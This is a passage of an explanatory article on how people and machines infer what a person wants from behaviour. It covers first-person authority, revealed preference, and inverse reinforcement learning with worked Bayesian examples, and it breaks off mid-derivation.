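# Learning what a person wants: inference from behaviour, first-person authority and reward learning

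## Two ways of learning what a person wants

Reward learning is a part of machine learning in which a computer system estimates what a person wants so that it can act on the estimate. The system infers the goal from what the person does, which options she picks and sometimes what she says, whereas in most software a programmer writes the goal down in advance. One family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), starts from observed behaviour and computes the desires that would explain it.

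People have always faced the same task with one another. A person learns what her friends want mostly by watching them and talking to them, but she usually knows what she wants without doing either. Philosophers of mind have written a great deal about this asymmetry. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether we can tell what somebody prefers from their choices alone.

In *Knowing What I Want*, the philosopher Alex Byrne illustrates the asymmetry with two officemates. Jim is sitting in his cubicle and wants a cup of tea, and he knows this without having to notice himself reaching for the kettle. To find out whether Pam wants a coffee, he has to ask her or look at what she does. Pam normally has coffee at about this time and is heading for the kitchen, so Jim concludes that she wants coffee. In fact she drank her coffee earlier and is going for a chocolate biscuit. Jim's reasoning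 was sensible, but her walk to the kitchen looks the same whichever she wants.

### Peculiar access and privileged access

Philosophers often describe Jim as having "privileged access" to his own mind. The phrase comes from Gilbert Ryle, who was attacking the very strong view that people are constantly aware of everything in their own minds and cannot be wrong about it. Byrne rejects this view too. Suppose Pam can't remember a new officemate's name at work, but on the train home she recalls that it is Andy. She believed all day that his name was Andy, which is why it came back to her later, but at the office she could not have told anyone that she believed it. So people can be in a state of mind without being able to report it.

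Byrne distinguishes two weaker claims that remain once the strong view is gone. The first is that people have *peculiar access* to their own minds, meaning a way of knowing them that does not work on anyone else's. Jim can know that he wants tea while sitting still, but he cannot learn what Pam wants that way. The second is that people have *privileged access*, meaning that Jim's beliefs about his own mind, formed in the usual way, are more likely to amount to knowledge than his beliefs about Pam's mind or, where the comparison makes sense, about his surroundings. For example, if Jim thinks it is raining because Pam came in with a wet umbrella, he may be wrong about the rain but still right that he believes it is raining.

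Jim's tea involves both kinds of access, which is probably why people fail to distinguish them. Moods make the difference easier to see. Someone who is anxious or depressed has a way of knowing it that her friends lack, but she is not obviously better at telling than they are. In an old joke, two behaviourists (people who think that all knowledge of minds comes from watching behaviour) greet each other with "You're fine! How am I?" Byrne remarks that with moods this is hardly a joke, since asking a friend how one is doing can be quite sensible.

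His other case is knowledge. Jim believes that he knows that John Ford directed *The Searchers*. That belief is riskier than the belief that Ford directed it, because Jim can only know it if Ford did direct it, while Ford could have directed it without Jim knowing. So Jim's belief about his own state is less secure than his belief about film history. Jim still has peculiar access to that state, because he needs no evidence about himself like the evidence he would need to conclude that Pam knows the same thing, such as her being a film buff.

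Byrne says that a person can have either kind of access without the other, though all the cases he works through are of peculiar access without privileged access. An example of the reverse would be a woman who learns about her own desires only by watching what she does, as a friend would. She has no special method, but she will be right more often than her friend because she is present for all of her actions and her friend sees perhaps a tenth of them.

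Peculiar access means that the person has a source of information that no observer shares. A machine trying to learn what she wants could benefit from that source even if she is no more accurate than the observer, since two sources that go wrong for different reasons are better than one. But only privileged access would justify giving her word more weight than the observer's guess.

In ordinary life we do give it more weight. If Jim says he wants tea, nobody argues. A person's sincere statement about her own present mind counts as true unless there is some reason to doubt it. This is called first-person authority, and it is stronger for some statements than for others. Byrne imagines Jim believing that he wants to be chief executive of the Dunder Mifflin Paper Company, or that he wants to stay single for ever. A friend could naturally ask whether he really does.

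Byrne doesn't spell out why ambitions should be different from tea, but he does say where the authority comes from. He thinks Jim earns it by what he does next, and that politeness has little to do with it. If Jim is given a cup of tea, he drinks it and looks pleased. A claim about wanting tea can be checked this way within minutes, many times a week, and Jim has a long record of being right. Nobody has a record like that for wanting to be chief executive. The opportunity may never come, and if it does, the person may be fifteen years older than when he said he wanted the job. If this is right, the authority of a person's word rests partly on behaviour, and an observer who has both can check one against the other.

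### What "want" can mean

The word "want" covers several things at once, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) shows. Nora desires tea. Typically she will make herself some. If she doesn't, she will feel the urge to, the thought of tea will be pleasant, her mind will keep going back to it, and tea will seem to her like a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects *is* the desire and which merely accompany it. This matters for inferring desires from behaviour because the effects don't always occur together.

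A passing urge, such as a craving for a mango, is a desire that is active now and may be gone in an hour. A standing desire persists even when the person isn't thinking about it. A man who wants to live by the sea still wants it while he is asleep or doing his tax return, though nothing he does at those times reveals it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), to desire something is to evaluate one item, while to prefer is to evaluate one item relative to another. Byrne illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, he wants to eat at the Indian restaurant and also at the sushi bar, and on balance prefers the Indian restaurant, though he still wants sushi. In the second, he dislikes both cuisines and his companion, but the companion would take offence if he cancelled dinner and would refuse to publish his poetry. He goes to the Indian restaurant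 as the least bad option, although he doesn't want to be there at all.

Many philosophers would object to that last description. On the most widely held theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, and by that standard the man at the Indian restaurant did want to go. Byrne calls the view that intentional action always involves desire something of a dogma, and points out that other states, such as intention, could lead a person to act. If the action-based theory is right, someone who watches behaviour observes desire more or less directly. But if Byrne is right, people regularly do what they don't want to do, and an observer who infers a desire from every action will attribute desires to people who don't have them.

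Finally, there is a person's considered judgement about what is worth pursuing. In Byrne's example, a man lying miserably on a sofa knows that a bike ride by the river would be good, because the sun is out and the exercise would cheer him up, but he has no wish to go. He isn't torn between the ride and the sofa, since he doesn't care about the sofa either. Some philosophers of welfare go further and appeal to the preferences a person *would* have after deliberating carefully and calmly with full information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the obvious problem that there seems to be no easy way to work out these "ideally considered" preferences from a person's actual ones.

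### Reward functions, policies and the inverse problem

In machine learning, a *reward function* represents all of this with a rule that gives each situation or outcome a number. A reward function for Pam at eleven in the morning might give 5 to eating a biscuit, 1 to drinking another coffee and 0 to staying at her desk. A *policy* describes what an agent does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in every situation. Pam's policy covers what she does when the biscuit tin is full, when it is empty, when the kitchen is locked and when her manager is standing in the doorway.

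Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for a policy that collects a lot of reward. IRL instead starts from behaviour and infers the reward function. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), these methods assume that a person's behaviour approximately maximises a sum of rewards over time, and then try to infer a reward function that explains what she did. Jim was doing this informally when Pam got up, and he met the usual difficulty that more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. If the 5 and the 1 were swapped, so that coffee had the higher reward, the new reward function would predict the same walk down the corridor. Jim could tell the two apart if he saw what she picked up in the kitchen.

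The numbers most naturally represent "want" in the sense of preference, since they put things in order. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a classic result which says that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms of rationality, a utility function can represent them. (A utility function scores outcomes, as a reward function does in this context.) But a single choice depends only on the order of the scores. If we add ten to the score of every option open to the man with the tedious companion, he still picks the same dinner. The numbers can therefore be exactly right about what he prefers without showing whether he wants any of the options.

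The other senses fit less well. The method assigns a high number to whatever moves someone to act, including an urge. A standing desire can have a number in principle, but it can be inferred from the data only if the person had occasion to act on it while somebody was recording. The method can go badly wrong with considered judgement, which is arguably what a helpful machine should give the most weight. A reward function fitted to the behaviour of the man on the sofa will rank the sofa above the bike ride, a ranking he himself would call a mistake.

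### Revealed and stated preference

IRL inherits this way of thinking from economics, where a *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's choices and a *stated preference* is one that she reports in words or on a scale. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory of consumer demand still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to start again from choices. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that economists widely regarded utility as unmeasurable, and that Samuelson wanted to base the theory of demand on things that one can observe. Later economists proved that the choice-based theory had the same implications as the utility theory it was meant to replace, and then showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Samuelson's attempt to remove utility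 from the theory thus led to methods for computing it, and IRL is recognisably related to those methods.

Scholars disagree about how radical Samuelson himself was. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues from Samuelson's early papers that by mid-1938 he had already settled on a version of utility theory that uses only the order of a person's preferences, and that his reputation as a young behaviourist is misleading.

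The simplest form of the method has a one-line definition. Write $C(B)$ for whatever a person chooses from a set of options $B$. Then

$$X \succcurlyeq Y \quad \text{if and only if, for some } B, \; X \in C(B) \text{ and } Y \in B.$$

Under this definition, $X$ is at least as good as $Y$ for her if she has ever chosen $X$ when $Y$ was available. If she has also chosen $Y$ when $X$ was available, she counts as indifferent between the two.

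The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest called Erna. Her host offers her fruit, but only one apple is left, so she politely takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Under the definition, the first choice means that taking nothing is at least as good for her as taking the apple, and the second means the reverse, so she is indifferent between them. This is clearly wrong. A friend at the table would see at once that she would like the apple but would also like not to take the last piece of fruit.

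In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Amartya Sen (1973) thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning about people through introspection and conversation, and had underestimated the difficulty of learning about them from what they do. Part of the problem is that the word "preference" had two meanings. Hausman (2012) reports the two main readings that Sen distinguishes. A preference ranking can order options by how much the person expects to benefit from them, or it can just represent her choices. Erna's manners influenced her choice at the table, so that choice is a poor guide to what she would enjoy.

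Another objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as desires, so nobody can recover the desires without knowing, or assuming, something about the beliefs. Beck retells a story about Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Someone who concludes that Sam likes spoonfuls of wasabi will make bad predictions about her next meal.

Revealed preference theory still has defenders. The boldest version says that a preference, as economists use the word, is just a pattern in choices, so there is nothing further for an observer to miss. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this view behaviourism and defend the opposite view, mentalism, which treats preferences as real states that we cannot observe directly, much as physicists think of electrons. Some recent philosophers reply that for many purposes economists can reasonably ignore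 what goes on inside the chooser. That seems reasonable for forecasting next year's tea sales, but it is much less convincing for a machine whose job is to bring Pam what she wants, because her choices are useful for that job only as evidence of what she wants.

A machine that learns only from actions is therefore in Jim's position as he watches Pam get up from her desk, and often in a worse one. Jim knows Pam's habits, can see her face, and can ask her if he is unsure. The machine may have only a log of what she did. It can miss a desire she never had occasion to act on, a false belief behind an action, or whether she did something gladly or because the alternatives were worse. Pam could often supply the missing information in one sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that her sentence can be taken either as one more piece of behaviour, on a par with her walk to the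 kitchen, or as a report from somebody with access to her own mind. How much the machine should learn from her answer depends on which of these it is, and on how often people are right when they say what they want.

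## Inferring desires from behaviour

When Jim guessed that Pam was going for coffee, he combined what he knew about her mornings with a rough idea of how people act on what they want. A machine can do the same with explicit probabilities. Suppose the office kitchen has a full pot of coffee and a full pot of tea every morning, and the machine has a log of which one Pam pours from. It estimates which drink she prefers in five steps.

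1. List the candidate reward functions. Two will do here: either coffee is worth 1 to Pam and tea 0, or tea is worth 1 and coffee 0.
2. Give each candidate a prior, meaning its probability before Pam has done anything. If the machine knows nothing about her, each gets one half.
3. Choose a model of how desire produces action, meaning a rule that takes a reward function and returns the probability of each thing Pam might do.
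4. Compute how probable her actual choices are under each candidate.
5. Multiply each prior by that probability and rescale the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes's rule, and the results are the posterior probabilities.

Nearly all the psychological assumptions are in the model of how desire produces action. Researchers call this model a planner, and *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) defines it as a map from reward functions to policies. Under the simplest planner, Pam always chooses the drink she prefers. Choosing coffee once would then show that she prefers coffee, but if she chose tea a week later, both candidate preferences would have probability zero and the calculation would break down.

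### The Boltzmann rule

The usual remedy is a planner that makes better options more likely and leaves worse ones possible:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta R(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta R(a')}}$$

Here $R(a)$ is the reward of option $a$, and the sum runs over all her options, so $P(a)$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta R(a))$. This is the Boltzmann rule, which machine-learning researchers also call softmax and economists call the logit model. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to taking the best option every time. If $\beta$ is negative, she favours the options that are worse for her.

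With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other is $\beta$ times the difference in reward, so here too only differences count. When an action matters mainly for what it leads to, the formula uses the total reward the person can expect after taking it instead of $R(a)$. Walking down the corridor is worth nothing to Pam in itself, but it gets a high value because there is coffee at the end.

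The randomness in this formula has two interpretations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the machine-learning work with a branch of economics that began estimating preferences from sequences of choices in the 1980s, and finds that both fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics. The economists assume that the person always takes the best option but knows things the observer doesn't, for instance that this morning's coffee smells burnt. In machine learning, the randomness is in the person's own choices. Some methods treat it as error, and others build it into the policy itself.

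Which reading is right hardly matters for forecasting what Pam will pour tomorrow, but it does matter for deciding what drink a machine should fetch her. If she poured tea on Thursday by mistake, bringing her coffee would have corrected the mistake, but if she chose tea because the coffee smelled burnt, the machine would have been wrong to bring her coffee.

### Three cups of coffee

Pam takes coffee three mornings in a row. With $\beta = 1$, someone who prefers coffee takes it on any given morning with probability $e/(e+1)$, or about 0.73, and someone who prefers tea takes coffee with probability 0.27. Three coffees in a row have probability 0.39 in the first case and 0.019 in the second. The priors are equal, so the posterior for "prefers coffee" is $0.39/(0.39 + 0.019)$, or about 0.95.

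For any $\beta$ the posterior is $1/(1+e^{-3\beta})$, so the same three cups can support very different conclusions:

| $\beta$ | Chance that a coffee-lover takes coffee on a given morning | Posterior for "prefers coffee" after three coffees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At $\beta = 0.2$ Pam is so erratic that three coffees are weak evidence of what she prefers. At $\beta = -1$ she tends to take the drink she likes less, so the machine should conclude that she prefers tea. It is implausible that Pam chooses this way, but the three coffees do nothing to rule it out, because they are exactly as probable if she prefers tea and $\beta = -1$ as if she prefers coffee and $\beta = 1$. An impossibility theorem extends this point to behaviour in general.

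One response is to treat $\beta$ as another unknown and give it a prior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) do this in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, using a prior that covers only positive numbers. That seems sensible for most people most of the time, but it rules out $\beta = -1$ before any data are considered.

The explanations so far have all assumed that Pam's choices depend on what she wants. Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that she takes coffee every morning out of habit, whatever she wants, and a 50 per cent chance that she follows the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 1$. Habit would make three coffees certain, so the probability of the data is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.39$, or about 0.70, if she prefers coffee, and $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.019$, or about 0.51, if she prefers tea. The posterior probability that she prefers coffee falls from 0.95 to about 0.58.

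Watching for longer doesn't help. After ten coffees in a row, the posterior for "prefers coffee" is down to 0.51, because habit predicts a long unbroken run. If Pam had instead taken coffee twice and tea once, the machine could rule out habit, and the posterior would be 0.73, even though she had drunk less coffee.

### Where the method came from and what is in use now

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in their 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They hoped it would help to model how people and animals learn, and give engineers a reward function for building a capable machine when nobody could write one down. Their method assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and did not use a Boltzmann rule.

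Many reward functions would make the same behaviour optimal. According to Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, Ng and Russell chose the one that makes the gap between the best action and the second-best as wide as possible. In Pam's case, this would make coffee better than tea by as much as the permitted range of numbers allows, but three cups are weak evidence for so strong a preference. The method also fails when two actions are equally good, because there is no gap to widen. Rawat and Rust report a more general criticism by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who object that the method treats the demonstrated behaviour as clearly better than every alternative, whereas real demonstrations are noisy and people care about things the model leaves out.

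In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir turned the problem into the five-step calculation and called it Bayesian IRL. They used the Boltzmann rule as the planner. Realistic problems have far too many reward functions to list, so their algorithm moves among them at random and tends to stay where the observed behaviour is probable. The share of time it spends near a reward function approximates that function's posterior. They also showed that Ng and Russell's older method amounts to choosing the single most probable reward function under one particular prior, which favours rewards that are zero nearly everywhere. The older method had therefore contained an unstated assumption about what people are likely to want.

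A machine that only copied Pam would copy her mistakes as well. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that once a machine has a good estimate of her reward function, it can look for a policy that serves her preferences better than her own behaviour does, and in their simulations it found one. This is the main attraction of IRL, but it also makes an error at the planner stage dangerous, because the machine will confidently "correct" behaviour that was never a mistake.

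Much current work descends from *maximum causal entropy* IRL, a method that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. When applied to drivers choosing routes, for example, the method describes each route by features such as minutes, distance and hills, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. It then adjusts the weights until simulated drivers accumulate, on average, as many minutes and hills as the real ones did. Many policies would match these averages, and the method selects the most random one, on the grounds that anything less random would assume more than the data support. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann form. In an early application, the approach correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the paths that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips held back for testing.

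Later methods replace the hand-picked features with neural networks. In adversarial IRL, researchers train one network to imitate the person's behaviour and another to distinguish the imitation from the real behaviour, then extract the reward function from the second network. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in global route quality.

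All this progress has been in scale. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose rationality is limited, and they note that the success of game-playing programs makes this omission awkward. If a program can beat every human at chess, human players are evidently not choosing the best moves. Several of the newest methods also learn directly from records of what happened next, without modelling how one situation leads to another. This assumes that the person's expectations match the facts, so these methods would draw the wrong conclusion from Sam's spoonful of wasabi.

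### How people do it

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested whether ordinary people make the same kind of calculation. They gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing a choice somebody had made. Half the students saw choices between bags of sweets, where the chosen bag always contained a particular sweet, X. They ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the chooser liked X. The other students saw choices between sets of electric shocks and ranked the cards by how well the chooser seemed to tolerate shock X.

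A person who chooses a bag containing only X over four bags with one other sweet each probably likes X. Someone who chooses X along with three other sweets over a single sweet may simply want more sweets. A Bayesian observer treats the second choice as weaker evidence of liking X, because almost anyone would make it, whatever they thought of X. In a worked example, Jern and colleagues suppose that each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the chooser, with a prior probability of 0.4 that X is worth 2. If the chooser then takes X over two other single sweets, that probability rises to 0.56.

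With sweets, the model's ranking of the cards had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, although the researchers had not adjusted any part of the model to fit the answers. They also tested versions that left out half of the calculation. One used only the probability of the choice if X were the favourite, and its correlation was −0.51. When only one bag was on offer, for example, the chooser was certain to take it whether X was her favourite or she hated X. Another version used only how surprising the choice was, and its correlation was 0.74.

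The result for shocks is less clear. The model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.90 with the average ranking, but the students disagreed with one another much more. Jern and colleagues compared their model with simple rules of thumb, such as counting how many options the chooser passed up. For 21 of the 39 students in the shock group, a single rule fitted better than the Bayesian model, though the best rule varied from student to student. With sweets, even ten rules combined could not fit the rankings of 13 of the 41 students better than the model did. So people seem to reason backwards from choices to desires when the options are pleasant, but many take short cuts when the options are unpleasant.

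A second experiment, with 160 people online, tested a question that the psychologist Darren Newtson had left open in the 1970s. He had proposed that a choice is better evidence of liking X when the chosen option contains little besides X, and when the chooser gives up a lot to get it, but he couldn't say what happens when these two principles conflict. Suppose Lee takes a bag with X and one other sweet, and gives up two bags of two sweets each. Rachel takes a bag with only X, and gives up two single sweets. The first principle favours Rachel as the one who likes X, and the second favours Lee. Under the Bayesian model, Rachel is slightly more likely to like X, and people agreed.

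In a third experiment, 30 people compared pairs of choices that would be equally informative if everyone always took the best option. In some pairs, one person had made a choice once and another had made the same choice several times. A perfect chooser would repeat herself every time, so the repetition would add no information. The participants still took the repeated choice as stronger evidence. They treated people as somewhat unreliable choosers, as a machine does when its $\beta$ is 1 and it learns something from Pam's third cup.

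These experiments measure how well the model predicts people's guesses. They can't show that the guesses are right, because the choosers were fictitious and had no preferences. The model also has a known fault, which economists illustrate with buses. If a commuter can drive or take a red bus, adding an identical blue bus shouldn't affect what we learn from her driving. But the Boltzmann rule treats the second bus as another option she rejected, so it infers a stronger preference for driving. Similarly, if Pam's kitchen had two identical pots of tea, her three coffees would give a posterior of 0.98 instead of 0.95. Jern and colleagues point out that other choice models avoid this and can be used in the same calculation.

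### Temptation and ignorance

The Boltzmann rule allows for mistakes, but only random ones, which cancel out over time. Someone who smokes every day may regret it and wish she could stop. Her mistakes, if that is what they are, all go in the same direction, so a machine using the rule would become more certain with every cigarette that she wants to smoke.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, deal with this by building particular human failings into the planner. One is hyperbolic discounting, in which a short delay greatly reduces how much a person values an immediate reward but hardly changes how much she values a distant one. In the simplest version, a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. A person who discounts this way takes \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's \$110 is worth only \$55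 to her today. Yet she prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, and when the thirtieth day comes she changes her mind and takes the \$100.

People differ in whether they foresee temptation. Evans and colleagues imagine a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets out for the café by the shortest route, which takes her past one of the doughnut shops, and she goes in. Her route makes sense if she wanted the café and failed to foresee the temptation, but not if she wanted doughnuts all along, because the other branch was closer to where she started. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the doughnuts.

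The machine now has to infer the person's preferences, her beliefs, how steeply she discounts the future and whether she foresees her own lapses, all from the same few walks. In one test, it observes the same person three times. She ends up at a doughnut shop twice and reaches the café once, by Beth's roundabout route. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, even though she went to the doughnut shop more often, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have little reason to go out of her way to avoid them. A model that doesn't include temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the long walk as noise.

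The researchers showed the same three walks to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. This shows that people don't just count visits, since nearly everyone would then have said doughnuts. The margin of error was 7 points, so 54 per cent isn't firm evidence of a majority.

Ignorance makes desires even harder to infer. Suppose Beth's route also passes a noodle shop, which is closed. If she didn't know that, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the café when she found the shop closed, rather than giving in to temptation. If she did know, we can't tell from her walk whether she likes noodles. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain walks like these in their own words, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that scored highest in the model.

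This approach seems clearly better than treating every lapse as random, but it has drawbacks. Each failing included in the model is another possible explanation for the same behaviour, so the same data support weaker conclusions, as happened when habit became a possibility in Pam's kitchen. The model can also identify only the failings that somebody included. Evans and colleagues' planner doesn't include habit, for example, so Pam's coffees would have to be attributed to something else. The researchers again tested the model by its agreement with human judges, and they list finding another standard as a priority for future work.

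### Watching someone who is still learning

All these planners assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same while the machine observes them, but it often changes. Someone who has just joined a film-streaming service may try a dozen genres before discovering that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her taste.

Giles and Chan use a small example to show that watching a beginner can help us infer what a person wants. A person has two buttons. One produces an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are switched. If they are switched half the time, the choice of button makes no difference, so someone who knows this presses at random and reveals nothing about which fruit she likes. Suppose a beginner who doesn't know this presses a button and gets an apple. She becomes more likely to press the same button again if she likes apples, and more likely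 to press the other if she doesn't. This change in her behaviour reveals her taste, even though what she thinks she has learned about the buttons is wrong.

But the observer has to know that she is a beginner. Giles and Chan ran simulations in a small grid world with 25 candidate reward functions, each of which started with a probability of 4 per cent. When the machine assumed that a learner's behaviour was already settled, it gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4 per cent even after 181 rounds. It usually did much better when it assumed roughly the right kind of learner, even if it got the learner's settings wrong.

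In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a machine can be sure of when it infers the preferences of someone who is still learning them. The learner chooses repeatedly and finds out how good each choice was. The machine sees only her choices and must estimate her reward function each day. How much it can be sure of depends on what it can assume about how she learns.

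Their weaker assumption is that she is a *no-regret* learner. Her regret is the total reward she would have had by taking the best option every day, minus the total she got. She is a no-regret learner if her regret grows more slowly than the number of days, so that her average daily regret shrinks towards zero. The assumption doesn't specify how she learns to do this.

In this case the machine can learn what is best for her simply by guessing each day that her favourite is whatever she chose the day before. Its losses are the same as hers, one day late, plus whatever it loses on the first day, when it has no earlier choice to copy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and her regret over $T$ days is at most $f(T)$, then the loss from following the machine's guesses is at most $1 + f(T)$. For example, if her regret is at most the square root of the number of days, then over 400 days she loses at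 most 20 points and the machine loses at most 21, or about a twentieth of a point per day. If she faces several different situations, the same method works in each of them, with one uninformed guess per situation.

But the machine can't learn the rest of her preferences, no matter how long it observes her. One example is enough to prove this. A woman orders a flat white at a café every day from her first visit. Perhaps it is the only drink she likes, or perhaps she likes everything on the menu equally and sees no reason to change. Her behaviour is identical in both cases, and she has no regret in either. No estimate can be close to both reward functions, so for at least one of them the machine's total error grows in proportion to the number of days. Even after a year of observation, the machine can't determine whether she would like another drink if the café ran out of milk.

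The stronger assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann rule, using her current estimate of how good each option is, and that her estimates converge on the truth. She then keeps trying everything now and again, and how often she takes an option shows how much she likes it. Write $p_t(a)$ for the share of days so far on which she chose $a$, and $|A|$ for the number of options. The machine's estimate is

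$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log p_t(a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \log p_t(a')\right) + \text{constant}.$$

Suppose she takes coffee on 60 per cent of days, tea on 30 per cent and hot chocolate on 10 per cent, and $\beta$ is 1. Relative to the average of the three drinks, the estimated rewards are about +0.83 for coffee, +0.14 for tea and −0.96 for hot chocolate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a limit on how far such estimates can be from her true rewards. If her own errors shrink at a typical rate, the machine's average error also shrinks towards zero.

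This guarantee holds only once she has tried every option at least once, and it is weak if she takes some of them very rarely. It also requires the machine to know $\beta$. When there are several situations, the guarantee gives less weight to errors in those she seldom enters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, a further bound on how closely the machine could match her probabilities of choosing each option.

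Together, the results imply that if a person always does what is best for her, she reveals only her favourite option, so the machine depends on her mistakes to learn how she ranks the others. She must also choose worse options less often, in exactly the proportions given by the Boltzmann rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that this is not a realistic picture of limited human rationality, because she would need to know precisely how good every option is to choose in those proportions.

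## What behaviour cannot settle

Even if a person never makes a mistake, her behaviour may not determine what she wants, because many reward functions make the same actions optimal. Watching her in new surroundings can remove most of this ambiguity. But if she does make mistakes and the observer doesn't know which actions are mistakes, any reward function can fit her behaviour, and watching her for longer doesn't help.

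### A person who never makes mistakes

Suppose Pam always does what is best for her. Some of the ambiguity in her behaviour is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same number to each, does not change how she ranks the outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not consider this kind of ambiguity a problem. It would matter only if a machine had to compare how much Pam wants coffee with how much Jim wants tea.

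Another change to the rewards, known as potential shaping, can cause trouble. Say Pam's break is long enough for one trip to the kitchen. At her desk she can stay put or walk to the kitchen, and in the kitchen she can pour a coffee before going back or go back without one. Here are two reward functions for her:

| Action | Only coffee matters | The kitchen matters too |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the desk | 0 | 0 |
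| Walk to the kitchen | 0 | 6 |
| Pour a coffee and go back | 10 | 4 |
| Go back without coffee | 0 | −6 |

In both columns a trip for coffee is worth 10 in total and a trip without coffee is worth 0, so Pam fetches a coffee either way. The general recipe is to give each situation $s$ a number $h(s)$, then pay Pam the number of the situation she enters and charge her the number of the one she leaves:

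$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the original reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to situation $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In the example, $h$ is 6 for the kitchen and 0 for the desk, and $\gamma$ is 1. The payments and charges cancel out over a complete trip, so, as Rawat and Rust explain, no choice of $h$ changes what Pam does.

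The added and subtracted rewards cancel only as long as actions keep leading to the same places. Suppose the kitchen is locked, so that walking there brings Pam back to her desk. If only coffee matters to her, she has no reason to set off. But the other reward function still gives 6 for the walk and never subtracts it, because she never gets into the kitchen. It therefore predicts that she will walk to the locked door, and a machine that wrongly treated it as her real reward function would encourage her to do so.

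Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of the same problem. Suppose Pam follows the Boltzmann rule, and we set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. This reward function fits her behaviour perfectly, and it is the true reward function with a particular shaping added. But it only restates how often she does each thing. If she pours coffee nine times out of ten, coffee gets a reward of −0.11 and the alternative gets −2.30, whatever she was hoping to achieve.

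To get a unique answer, we need extra information. Pam's break has four unknown rewards, but we can learn only two independent numbers from her behaviour: how likely she is to set off, and how likely she is to pour once she is there. In general, there is one unknown too many for each situation. Economists often choose an "anchor action" in each situation and assume they know its reward. If we assume that staying at the desk and coming back without coffee are both worth 0, only the first column of the table is left.

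But the assumption has to be true. If Pam hates leaving the kitchen empty-handed, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though they predict her behaviour perfectly. Some anchors are fairly believable. Rawat and Rust describe research by Lee and colleagues on people who read serialised fiction. Readers can stop at any point, so the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero and estimated the other rewards relative to that.

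We can also watch the person in a second environment. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that behaviour in two environments determines the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different results in each. In the example, we could see what Pam does on a day when she knows the kitchen is locked.

Some learning methods try to separate the shaping from the reward, so that the reward will still be right when the environment changes. In 2018, Fu and colleagues tested one such method, adversarial IRL, on a simulated four-legged robot. When they disabled two of the legs, a robot trained by an older imitation method failed completely, while one trained on the reward from adversarial IRL found a new way to crawl. The proof that this method finds the right reward assumes that the outcome of every action is certain and that rewards depend only on the situation, not on the action. These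 conditions are demanding, since people often care how they get somewhere.

### A person whose rationality is unknown

All these remedies assume that we know how Pam gets from what she wants to what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption and ask what an observer could still learn. Their observer knows exactly how the world works and knows Pam's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never come up.

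They split the policy $\pi$ into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$. A pair is *compatible* with the policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces it:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

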